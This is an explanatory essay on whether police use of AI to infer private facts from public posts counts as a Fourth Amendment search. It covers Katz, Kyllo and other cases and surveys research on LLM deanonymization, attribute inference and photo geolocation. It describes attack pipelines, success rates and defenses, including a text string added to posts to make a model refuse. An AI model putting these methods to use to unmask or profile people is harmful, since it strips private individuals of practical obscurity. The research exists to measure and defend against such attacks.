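# Sense-enhancement doctrine and AI inference: when does deducing a private fact from public data count as a search?

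## What counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Judges built most of the law on it around physical acts, such as entering a house, opening a package or tapping a telephone line. Computer systems can now deduce private facts from material that anyone may read. Suppose a police department collects everything a woman has posted publicly over the past year and feeds it to a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can answer questions about new text. The department uses the model to infer that she is probably pregnant. She has never said so, but she stopped mentioning wine in March, has been asking about iron-rich food and has cancelled a diving trip. The police made this inference without entering her home, listening at her door or looking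 through her wall.

In ordinary English, police who look for something and find it have searched for it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case on police access to phone-location records, relied on an 1828 dictionary that defines searching as looking "over or through for the purpose of finding something". In constitutional law, the word has a narrower meaning. A search is a government act that the Fourth Amendment regulates, and a good deal of deliberate looking, such as an officer watching a street corner for an hour, falls outside it.

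### Two questions, in order

*Identifying Fourth Amendment Values* (Yoo and Jagasia, 2024) explains that courts first decide whether a search occurred and, if it did, whether it was reasonable. If the police neither searched nor seized anything, the Amendment doesn't require them to have a warrant or a reason. Unless some other law prohibited it, the department could run the woman's posts through the model because a detective was curious, and then do the same for every other woman in town.

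A practice that counts as a search is still lawful if it is reasonable. When officers look for evidence of a crime, a reasonable search generally means one with a warrant, an order from a magistrate who has no stake in the investigation. The magistrate must find probable cause, which the Court in *Chatrie*, following older cases, described as a "fair probability" that evidence will turn up in the place to be searched. The justices have always declined to quantify that probability. The warrant must also be particular, meaning that it describes what the officers may search and take precisely enough that they cannot rummage. This requirement grew out of opposition to the writs of assistance of the colonial period, which let British customs officials look wherever they pleased for smuggled goods. Yoo and Jagasia recount how James Otis denounced the writs in Boston in 1761, in a speech that John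 Adams later treated as the first act of the Revolution.

A warrant's main function is to have a judge, rather than the police, decide whether a search is justified. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth to catch a man phoning betting information across state lines. They had strong grounds for suspicion, listened only while he was in the booth, and recorded just 18 minutes of talk. The government asked the Court to approve the operation after the fact, arguing that a judge would surely have authorized it beforehand. The Court refused because the agents had set those limits themselves, without a judge. Searches without a warrant are unreasonable unless they fit one of a few exceptions, such as consent, an emergency or a search that accompanies an arrest.

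It is less obvious how a magistrate would write a warrant for an inference. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Katz*, objected that nobody can describe with particularity a conversation that has not happened yet. The majority thought a narrow enough order could meet that requirement. A predicted pregnancy raises the same problem because the prediction does not exist until the model runs. The order could probably solve it in a similar way, by naming the person, the data and the question that the police may use the model to answer.

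If officers break these rules, a defendant can ask the trial court to suppress the evidence, which means keeping it, and often whatever it led to, away from the jury. This is the exclusionary rule, and it has a large gap. Since *United States v. Leon* (1984), evidence usually stays in when officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later proves invalid. To defeat that exception, as Justice Samuel Alito summarized it in his *Chatrie* dissent, a defendant must show one of four things:

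- the officer's sworn statement was knowingly or recklessly false;
- the magistrate rubber-stamped the application;
- the statement was "bare bones";
- the application was so deficient on its face that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

In Okello Chatrie's case, the trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. The Supreme Court declined to consider the good-faith question, and according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the exception will almost certainly apply when the lower court returns to it. Alito thought this made the ruling an advisory opinion. The majority answered that courts may settle the constitutional question first to guide officers and magistrates. Either way, the case that sets the rule for a new technique may well do nothing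 for the defendant who brought it. Exclusion also helps only people whom the government prosecutes. The woman in the example faces no charge, so there is no trial from which a court could exclude the prediction.

### Physical intrusion and the *Katz* test

A search occurs if the government's conduct meets either of two tests. Under the older test, the government conducts a search when it "obtains information by physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area", a formula that the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes. Until the 1960s this was in practice the only test, and it was poorly suited to electronic surveillance. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held that a wiretap was not a search because the agents had not trespassed on the defendants' property. It reached the same result in *Goldman v.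 United States* (1942), where agents in the office next door had held a listening device against the wall. In *Silverman v. United States* (1961), the device entered the premises, and the Court found a violation. In both *Goldman* and *Silverman*, agents overheard private conversations in a room, and the outcome depended on whether the device had crossed the wall.

The trespass test still applies. The Supreme Court relied on it in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had attached a GPS tracker to a car. The test does not protect a woman whose posts are public, unless an officer broke into her account or phone to get them.

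The Court in *Katz* held that trespass no longer controlled the question. Anyone could see the man inside the partly glass phone booth, but he had tried to shut out "the uninvited ear". The Amendment, the majority wrote, "protects people, not places". Under the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's concurrence, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that meets two conditions: the person has shown that they actually hold it, and society is prepared to recognize it as reasonable. Harlan added that deciding what protection people get still usually requires reference to a place, so a conversation in a closed booth is protected but one in the open is not.

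No one has settled how judges should determine what society considers reasonable. The *Chatrie* majority pointed to historical "guideposts" rather than fixed rules, chiefly the aims of securing the "privacies of life" against arbitrary power and obstructing "a too permeating police surveillance". Gorsuch asked whether the test is empirical, about the privacy people actually expect, or normative, about the privacy they ought to have, and he thought judges unsuited to either inquiry. Scholars have also criticized this body of law as incoherent for decades, and Yoo and Jagasia begin their attempt to find some order in it by listing such criticisms.

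This uncertainty has practical consequences for inference. Suppose the police work out that a woman is pregnant from her posts about food and travel. A judge who took an empirical approach might ask whether people would be surprised that the police can do this, and many probably would be. A judge who reasoned from precedent would be more likely to ask only whether she had published the posts.

Gorsuch would go back to the text and ask whether the government had searched someone's "papers" or "effects". That approach helped Chatrie, because Gorsuch considered his location log a kind of diary and so his property. It would not obviously help a woman whose pregnancy the police had predicted. Alito objected in the same case that a man may own a file about his movements without owning the historical facts of where he went. Her pregnancy is that kind of fact, and the police own the file that contains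 the prediction.

### Exposure to the public and to third parties

Two rules exclude information from protection under the *Katz* test. The first, from *Katz* itself, is that "[w]hat a person knowingly exposes to the public" gets no protection, even if the exposure happens at home. The Court later applied this rule to a car's movements on public roads in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), to a back yard that officers viewed from an aircraft in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), and to garbage left at the curb in *California v. Greenwood* (1988). Public posts look like an easier case, since they are meant to be open to strangers.

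Much depends, though, on what the woman exposed. She knowingly exposed some sentences about food and a trip. On one reading of the rule, anyone who publishes a text accepts whatever a reader can infer from it, so she exposed her pregnancy too. On the other, she exposed only the words and kept private the one fact she never mentioned. The second reading has some support in the next sentence of *Katz*, where the Court wrote that what a person "seeks to preserve as private, even in an area accessible to the public", may still have protection. The justices were thinking of a man who closes a door behind him. They had no reason in 1967 to consider whether staying silent about a fact also counts as seeking to preserve it as private, because the only readers were human and a writer could guess roughly what they would notice.

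The second rule, the third-party doctrine, is that a person keeps no Fourth Amendment protection in information given voluntarily to someone else. It rests on two cases in which the Court found no search. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the police obtained a man's canceled checks and deposit slips from his bank, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), they learned from the telephone company which numbers a subscriber had dialed. The Court reasoned that the customers had handed over the information in the ordinary course of business and taken the risk that the company would pass it on. If the police department adds the woman's card payments to her posts, *Miller* is why it may not need a warrant for the payments, at least under the Constitution.

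The Court has narrowed the third-party doctrine by refusing to apply it to phone-location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and again in *Chatrie*, though it left *Miller* and *Smith* in place. Gorsuch wondered whether anyone seriously believes that Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists and doctors. His complaint is about the records themselves, and inference adds a further difficulty. Under *Miller*, a customer takes the risk that the bank will repeat what he told it, but he never told it what a model might deduce from a sequence of three hundred payments.

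### Why private companies are outside it

The Fourth Amendment restrains government officials, so a retailer that predicts pregnancies to sell prams does not violate it, however good the predictions. The *Katz* majority said that protection of a person's "right to be let alone by other people" is left largely to state law. This holds even when the private conduct is a crime and the government benefits from it. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Court let federal prosecutors keep papers that private individuals had stolen and passed to them.

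However, when a private party acts as the government's instrument or agent, its search counts as the government's. Gorsuch took this rule from *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) and applied it to Google, which had gone through users' records because a warrant compelled it to. A department therefore could not escape the Amendment by ordering a company to run the model. But the rule only makes the company's act a government act, so a court would still have to decide whether running the model was a search.

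### Acquiring, analyzing, using

In surveillance, an agency acquires data, analyzes it, and uses the result. In the example, the police download the posts, run the model, and then use the answer, for example by questioning the woman or telling another agency. The classic tests apply mainly to the first step. The trespass test concerns how officers obtained information. Yoo and Jagasia observe that many of the cases depend on whether the officers were standing somewhere they were allowed to be when they gathered it. In *Chatrie*, too, the Court located the search at the moment the police "acquire" the location data.

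This focus is stronger because whether an act is a search does not depend on what it finds. The act is "good or bad when it starts", in a phrase from 1948 that the *Chatrie* majority repeated. The Court used this rule against the government, which had argued that two hours of Chatrie's movements happened to reveal nothing intimate. Under the same rule, the woman cannot argue that reading her posts became a search once the model returned something as private as a pregnancy. The deduction can count as a search only if it is a separate act that a court could classify before anyone knew the answer.

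There is precedent for treating the examination of lawfully obtained material as a separate search. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walter v. United States* (1980), federal agents lawfully obtained a dozen cartons of films whose labels indicated that they were obscene, then projected several reels without a warrant. *United States v. Wilson*, a 2017 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, summarized *Walter* as holding that the viewing implicated the Amendment because the private party who first had the boxes had looked only at the labels. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a freight carrier opened a damaged package and found white powder, and a federal agent tested a trace of it. The Supreme Court analyzed the chemical test separately and held that it was not a search, since it could disclose only whether the powder was cocaine. A model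 that processes a year of someone's public posts can disclose far more, but those posts are not private effects, as the films and the package were when the agents examined them.

Information sensitivity may offer a better argument for treating an inference as a search. Yoo and Jagasia find that it is one of the kinds of evidence the justices weigh when they decide whether a search occurred, and a pregnancy is equally sensitive however the police learn of it. But in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the case law on AI and surveillance as in its infancy, and the few decisions it found mostly concern cameras.

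Courts tend to consider the third step, use, only when they reach the second question, whether a search was reasonable. According to Alito, the Court in *Maryland v. King* (2013) upheld the collection of DNA from people under arrest in part because a state statute regulated how officials could use the records. Taking the DNA was already a search, so the justices had a reason to look at what happened afterward. A court that finds that reading public posts is not a search does not reach the question of reasonableness.

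## What AI systems can infer from public and innocuous data

The pregnancy example depends on a model being able to infer a private fact from a year of public posts. Computer scientists call this attribute inference. The model predicts a personal trait, such as age, health or religion, from data that does not state it. Computer scientists have also tested deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record or account to a named person. The police could use both on the same account to identify the writer and infer facts the writer has not disclosed.

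*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) takes an example from a public dataset. The writer of a post complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a mall that was crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer) and the price of karak, a milky tea. They also remember coming home from school in 2010 and watching the opening of the Asian Games. The post doesn't state the writer's city or age, but the district is in Doha, and a schoolchild of 2010 would now be about 28 to 33.

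### From postcodes to forum posts

Removing names has never hidden people very well. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the U.S. population. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a handful of film preferences to match ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. The same year, Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted personal traits from the pages people had liked on Facebook. All of this work relied on data that was already structured, and on specialists who could write software to match it or make predictions from it.

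Lermen, Paleka and colleagues argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that pseudonymous accounts were fairly safe because forum posts are unstructured text, so unmasking an account took skilled manual work that investigators saved for high-value targets. This began to change in 2023, when Robin Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could infer from people's Reddit posts where they lived, what work they did and how much they earned.

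Language models can now match the older attacks too. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as code or web search and choose their own next step. They drew 1,000 users from the Netflix data, took a few ratings from one user's history, blurred the scores and dates, and asked the agent which history the ratings came from. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56.0% for the original method (60.2% with a looser tolerance on dates). With eight ratings, every method scored above 97%. The agents needed only a plain-English instruction to compare films, scores and dates, whereas Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design a formula.

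Ko and colleagues also studied the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They discarded histories in which people had plainly identified themselves and picked 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. For 10 of these, a web-searching agent produced a name that the researchers could corroborate with public evidence. Because they had chosen promising cases, the success rate for the whole dataset can't be inferred from this result. Each name also linked the person to everything else they had typed, which could include searches about illness, debt or a family crisis.

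### Putting names to accounts at scale

Two measures matter in the rest of these experiments. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. A system that answers only when nearly certain will usually have high precision and low recall.

Lermen and colleagues first tested a web-searching agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers knew who these users were because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each person's forum activity, removing names, handles and anything else that would allow a direct search but keeping details such as institutions and interests. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and otherwise abstained, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each profile cost between $1 and $4. To limit misuse,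 the researchers did not publish the agent, its prompts or its settings, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly.

This test gives only one pair of figures for precision and recall, and it cannot separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. The researchers therefore built a separate pipeline without web search. It started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, in four stages:

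- Extract: a model turns each user's comments, stories and biography into a short profile.
- Search: software converts every profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together, and retrieves the 100 accounts nearest to a given LinkedIn profile.
- Reason: a cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100 or abstains, and a stronger model then examines the chosen pair.
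- Calibrate: the stronger model gives its confidence as a number, and the researchers accept only matches above a threshold, which they can raise until precision is as high as they want.

The baseline for comparison was the Netflix method, adapted to 332 professional attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. At 99% precision, it found 0.1% of the matches. The Search stage alone found 4.4%, and the full pipeline found 45.1%, so most of the gain came from having a model compare the candidates closely. At 90% precision, recall fell only from 68.3% among 1,000 candidates to 55.2% among 89,000.

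People who post more are easier to identify. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two artificial accounts and tried to reconnect them. At 90% precision, the pipeline reconnected 3.1% of users whose two accounts had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would recognize the same clues as their models, which mainly reduce the cost by doing in minutes what could take a person hours. Pseudonymous users had relied on practical obscurity, the privacy that exists because information takes too much work to find and combine. A detective could always have done this work for one suspect. At $1 to $4 per account, a police department could try it on 10,000 accounts for $10,000 to $40,000. Under the mosaic theory, the falling cost of surveillance has become a legal argument in its own right.

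The test profiles were probably easier to identify than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide and may write more freely about their work than someone with a secret account. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for other profiles, because a well-calibrated system will abstain when it has too little evidence. That is plausible, but they could not check it on people who had really concealed their identity. Their closest test used interviews with 125 scientists that Anthropic had published in redacted form. The agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and apparently misidentified 2 others, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

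In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, so that they would know whom each one described. They blocked that forum from the search results. The five best of their 15 model set-ups identified 47.0% to 48.3% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. When the right person appeared in the search results, a model identified them 91.2% of the time.

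Even without web search, three of the open-weight models could also name 15% to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. A legal rule about what the police may look up would not cover those identifications. Wen and Li warn that their subjects all have a public presence online, so the figures do not describe the general population.

### Inferring traits

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test of attribute inference on real posts. The researchers took 93,591 comments by 208 Reddit users from PANDORA, a dataset that records users' age and sex from labels on their accounts, and filtered out comments that directly revealed either fact. They compared three methods, all using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Among users for whom all three methods produced an answer, the methods were right 82% to 95% of the time, though the scoring for age was generous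 because any predicted range that contained the true age counted as correct. Staab's original method, which gives the model a user's whole comment history and asks it to infer their age and sex, scored highest, but it failed for seven users whose histories were too long for the model to process at once.

Khan and colleagues designed their own, slightly less accurate method to show which posts an inference rests on. It typically cited about 3% of a user's posts. A court that wanted to check how the police had reached a conclusion would need a record like this, but it would be incomplete. A model given only the cited posts recovered the trait 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. The rest of the evidence was presumably spread across the user's other posts.

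People's comments on non-political topics also reveal their political views. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o up to 100 recent comments from each of 1,992 Reddit users and asked whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall and would be about 0.5 for random guessing here. Comments from a single non-political forum gave 0.61. When the researchers combined the guesses about each user and kept only the most confident, the score rose to 0.80, close to the 0.83 they got from openly political comments. Unlike Kosinski's kind of prediction, which needed a model trained on many people's likes and traits, this method needed only a prompt. However, the users were popular members of partisan forums, and people with milder views would probably be harder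 to classify.

Health is more sensitive, and the evidence on it comes from people's conversations with AI systems. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferences from such conversations. The figure was 74.6% for facts about mental health. A company usually holds these conversations, so the police would rely on the third-party doctrine rather than the rule about public exposure.

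### Where a photograph was taken

De Montjoye needed phone data to get his four points, each a place and a time. AI models can now infer some of these points from a person's dated photographs, even after a website has removed the location data that cameras attach. The models infer the location only from what is visible in the picture, unlike devices that use radio to detect people through walls.

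Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs, mostly in California, including selfies and pictures of homes, and asked 13 models where each was taken. They gave the same task to 268 people with little or no experience of it. An answer counted as precise if it was within 1,850 feet of the true location, the distance California's privacy statute uses to define precise location. With one guess, the people were precise 6.0% of the time, GPT-5 17.4% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%. GPT-5's median error was 4.35 km, compared with 37.2 km for the people, although it gave a usable answer for only 78% of the photographs. The models did worse on private homes than on portraits taken elsewhere.

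*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and direct indications of the place. In its method, a model lists the visual clues before guessing, then uses web searches to narrow the location from country to street. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photographs within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km, at about 17 cents each. GPT-5 mini placed 17.0% within 1 km using this method, compared with 7.6% when simply asked for the location. The photographs differ from Luo's, so the two studies do not establish a trend. Both models are small and cheap, and a police department could probably do better with a larger one.

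The clues were mostly ordinary. Plants, climate and terrain helped identify the region, and signs figured in 69.2% of the photographs that Gemini located to within 1 km. To avoid revealing the location, a photographer would have to notice these background details before posting the picture.

### How well defenses hold

The usual way to anonymize a text is to mask names, places and organizations. Wen and Li tried this on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. Masking lowered the models' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The clue is often an ordinary phrase, such as a description of someone's role alongside a project and a time period, which contains little that masking software would detect.

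Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and brought the average down to 34.2%. Some models still identified the right person because they treated the contradictions as transcription errors. An instruction not to identify anyone brought the average down to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to include such an instruction, and the police would write their own instructions.

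Defenses against attribute inference protect some traits much better than others. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), Shen, Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite Reddit-style texts to remove revealing details unnecessary to the writer's point. The average accuracy of guesses about eight traits fell from 65% to 35%. Accuracy fell from 59% to 10% for location, but guesses about gender were still right 73% of the time, and guesses about income were no less accurate than before. Gender is hard to protect partly because there are few options, so even a poorly informed guess is often right.

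*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that rewrites a post and adds a string of text to make a model refuse to answer. On open-source models, this reduced the accuracy of attribute inference from around 50% to below 5%. Finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI do not fully reveal. Against GPT-4o, the researchers could therefore only rewrite the posts, and the model's accuracy fell from about 71% to between 27% and 41%, depending on the texts and the rewriting model.

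Hiding one clue in a photograph may achieve little. Xu, Iha and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoCloak* that after they removed a distinctive storefront, a model could give the same answer from the rest of the scene. Their software can also replace clues or add misleading ones. It cut GPT-5's city-level accuracy from 32.2% to 9.5%, though GPT-5 still identified the correct state 60.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues edited several details to point to the same false location, which cut the share of photographs that Gemini placed within 1 km of the true location from 25.7% to 3.8%. An attacker may also have more than one picture. In a small test, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) had GPT-5 combine three protected photographs from the same post. GPT-5 placed none of the posts within 1 km, but it placed a quarter of them within 25 km.

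All these defenses must be applied before the owner shares the material, so they don't protect copies that the police have already collected. A false background will also be of little use to people who want their friends to recognize where they went on holiday.

### From a test set to a whole city

A model that does well in a test can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1% of the people in a city of one million have a certain illness. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 9,000 people who have the illness and 99,000 who don't.

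| | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the illness | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Do not have it | 990,000 | 99,000 | 891,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 108,000 | 892,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 9,000 divided by 108,000, or 8.3%. If the police used the same model on 1,000 patients of a clinic where half had the illness, it would flag 450 people correctly and 50 wrongly, for a precision of 90%. Precision is higher at the clinic only because the base rate, the share of people who have the trait, is higher. To reach even 50% precision in the city, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 0.9% of people without the illness, instead of 10%. Running a second, equally good model on the 108,000 people flagged would raise precision to 45%, but only if the two models made unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same clues in the same posts.

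Published tests often have favorable base rates. About half of the Reddit users in the study by Lee and colleagues belonged to each party, and every LinkedIn profile in the main pipeline test by Lermen and colleagues had a matching account to find. The latter also considered what happens when matches are rare, using Reddit histories that they had split in two. Let *p* be the share of accounts that have a match at all. Let *t* be the share of those that the system matches correctly and *m* the share that it matches to the wrong person. Let *f* be the share of accounts without a match for which it names someone anyway. Then:

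precision = *pt* / (*pt* + *pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p*, the share of accounts with a match, is small, precision depends mainly on *f*, the rate of wrong guesses for accounts without one. The researchers calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision by abstaining nearly all the time. But they had only 5,000 accounts without a match from which to estimate *f*, and at that base rate a single wrong guess among them would lower precision to about 4%. The result therefore depends on the system having made no such error in the sample, and 5,000 accounts are too few to show that errors would be rare enough in a real population.

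An 8.3% chance would hardly amount to the "fair probability" that a magistrate needs for a warrant. But the flag still raises the estimated probability of the illness eightfold. If producing the flag was not a search, the police could use it to decide whom to question or watch.

A wrong inference can also do harm. Of the 108,000 people on the list, 99,000 do not have the illness, and any of them might have to answer questions about it or find that an employer has heard about the prediction. They would struggle to disprove it without handing over medical records, which are more private than anything the model used. Errors in deanonymization attribute one person's words to another. If the agent had named the wrong person for one of the AOL histories, that person would have been linked to a stranger's searches about debt and illness. Wen and Li found that when the right name was in the search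 results but the model chose someone else, it named a specific, unrelated person in 81.6% of cases.

These errors are probably more common for people who write differently from others of their age or background, because models learn how people in those groups tend to write. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three texts whose style did not fit the writer's age. The models misjudged the ages, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Three texts are too few to show how common the problem is, but an officer who got a confident answer about such a writer would have little reason to doubt it.

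## Devices that extend the senses, and the Kyllo test

The U.S. Supreme Court has not decided whether police conduct a search when they use a model to deduce a private fact, but it has decided several cases on sense-enhancing technology, meaning devices that let an officer perceive what unaided senses could not. The main test comes from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which involved a heat-detecting camera. A court ruling on the pregnancy prediction would probably consider that test early on, because the justices wrote it to limit how far new technology can shrink people's privacy.

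### Beepers and aircraft

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a drum of chloroform they suspected the buyers would use to make drugs. They followed the car carrying the drum, lost sight of it, and used the signal to find the drum again near a cabin. The Court held that this was not a search. Anyone on the road could have watched the car, so the officers learned only what they could have learned by keeping it in view. Yoo and Jagasia quote the Court as seeing no constitutional bar to police "augmenting their sensory faculties" with the technology in that case. The justices left open how they would treat "dragnet-type law enforcement practices".

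A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents put the same kind of beeper in a can of ether and kept monitoring it after the can was taken into a house. They could tell that the can was inside, which nobody could have observed from the street, and the Court held that the monitoring was a search. The case came out differently from the earlier one because this beeper was inside a house. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the agents invaded privacy even before they learned anything significant, writing that a bathtub is less private when the plumber is in the room, even if the plumber's back is turned.

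In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police did not conduct a search when they flew 1,000 feet above a back yard with a ten-foot fence and saw marijuana with the naked eye. The yard was part of the home's curtilage, the area immediately around a house, which the Fourth Amendment protects along with the house itself. But the Court reasoned that anyone flying there could have looked down and seen the same plants. In a footnote, it allowed that aerial observation might become invasive if "modern technology" revealed things that people could not otherwise perceive.

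In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), police looked from a helicopter at 400 feet into a greenhouse with part of its roof missing. Four justices found no search because anyone could legally have flown at that height. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote, but she asked whether people flew there regularly enough to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. She ruled against Riley because he had not shown that such flights were rare. Her distinction between what the public may do and what it usually does is important for applying the last element of the *Kyllo* test to AI.

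In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the government photographed an industrial complex from the air with a mapping camera that captured far more detail than the naked eye could. The Court held that this was not a search either, but stressed that the site was not next to a private home and that the photographs revealed no intimate details. It also suggested that using equipment the public cannot generally get, such as a satellite, might require a warrant. By the end of the 1980s, the police could use a device without a warrant to follow a car or photograph a factory, but not to monitor a can inside a house. The Court had not yet decided how far officers could enhance their view of a home from a public street.

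### The thermal imager

In 1991, William Elliott, an Interior Department agent, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home, part of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers usually need high-intensity lamps, which give off a lot of heat. At 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, Elliott and another officer, Dan Haas, scanned the building from Elliott's car with a thermal imager. The device converted infrared radiation, which people can't see, into a picture in which warm surfaces were white and cool ones black. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the roof over the garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the home, and that Kyllo's unit was much warmer than its neighbors. Elliott concluded that Kyllo was using halide lamps. A magistrate issued a warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

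The trial court refused to suppress the evidence. It found that the imager emitted no rays, could not penetrate walls and had shown no people or activity inside. The court of appeals first ruled for Kyllo, then withdrew that opinion and ruled against him after the panel's membership changed. It reasoned that he had not tried to conceal the heat and that the agents had seen only hot spots on the outside of a building.

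The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Souter, Thomas, Ginsburg and Breyer joined. Justice Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices O'Connor and Kennedy.

The government mainly argued that the imager had detected only heat from the outer surface of the house. Scalia replied that the recorder in *Katz* had likewise picked up only sound waves that reached the outside of the phone booth. He reasoned that if the police were free to collect whatever leaves a building, a homeowner would have no defense against a powerful directional microphone or future devices that could show everything people did indoors.

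The government also argued that the scan had revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that all details of a home are intimate, and he thought any other rule would be unworkable because an officer cannot know before a scan what it will pick up. Even this crude imager might show when "the lady of the house" took her sauna. In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted *Kyllo* for the principle that protection does not depend on "the quality or quantity of information" the government gets.

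Scalia said the rule was meant to preserve "that degree of privacy against government" that people had when the country adopted the Fourth Amendment. In 1791, an official who wanted to know what was happening in a house had to go inside or find a witness, and the rule was supposed to keep that roughly true however good the equipment became. The majority therefore considered devices still in development as well as the Oregon scan, citing Justice Department projects on radar that could detect people through walls.

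Stevens would have restricted only devices that give officers "the functional equivalent of actual presence" in a private place, and he thought a blurry picture of a warm roof fell far short of that standard. The majority and the dissent also disagreed about whether it mattered that the agents had inferred the lamps from the heat. The majority held that the scan was an unlawful search and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the tips and utility bills alone would have justified the warrant.

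### Testing a language model against the rule

Stevens numbered four elements in the majority's rule. Under it, the police conduct a search when they obtain information:

1. by sense-enhancing technology;
2. about the interior of a home;
3. that they could not otherwise have obtained without physically intruding on a constitutionally protected area;
4. "at least where" the technology is not in general public use.

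In the pregnancy example, the woman's lawyer would have trouble with every element of the test, beginning with the technology. The model processes words that an officer could read on any screen, whereas the thermal imager registered radiation that no officer could see. The lawyer might reply that the model detects patterns no human reader could, since nobody can hold thousands of posts in mind at once. But each device in the earlier cases either gathered a signal or gave officers a better view of something, and a model that processes posts does neither. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph or separates a whisper from background noise would be a closer case, because it lets an officer see or hear more of what the camera or microphone recorded.

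This prediction, at least, also fails the requirement that the information concern the interior of a home. A pregnancy is a fact about a woman's body, wherever she is. Other inferences from the same posts might come closer, for example that someone has moved in with her or that she is usually asleep by ten. Stevens complained that the majority's wording was broad enough to cover very indirect conclusions about a home. On his reading, an officer who used an infrared camera to watch a man carry a pizza through a side door at night might have searched the house, because the officer could conclude that someone inside likes pizza. A court that accepted this reading might protect against some predictions about domestic life.

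Stevens also thought the rule should not be confined to homes, since a device that reached into an office or a telephone booth would be just as intrusive. For attribute inference, limiting the rule to homes excludes much more than other buildings, because someone's health, religion or politics isn't located in any building.

The third element depends on what the police could have learned without the technology. If a patient detective could have noticed the change in the woman's posts about wine and diving, the police could have reached the same answer without entering her home. Lermen and colleagues thought a skilled investigator could recognize the clues their models used. If the same is true of clues to pregnancy, this element fails too.

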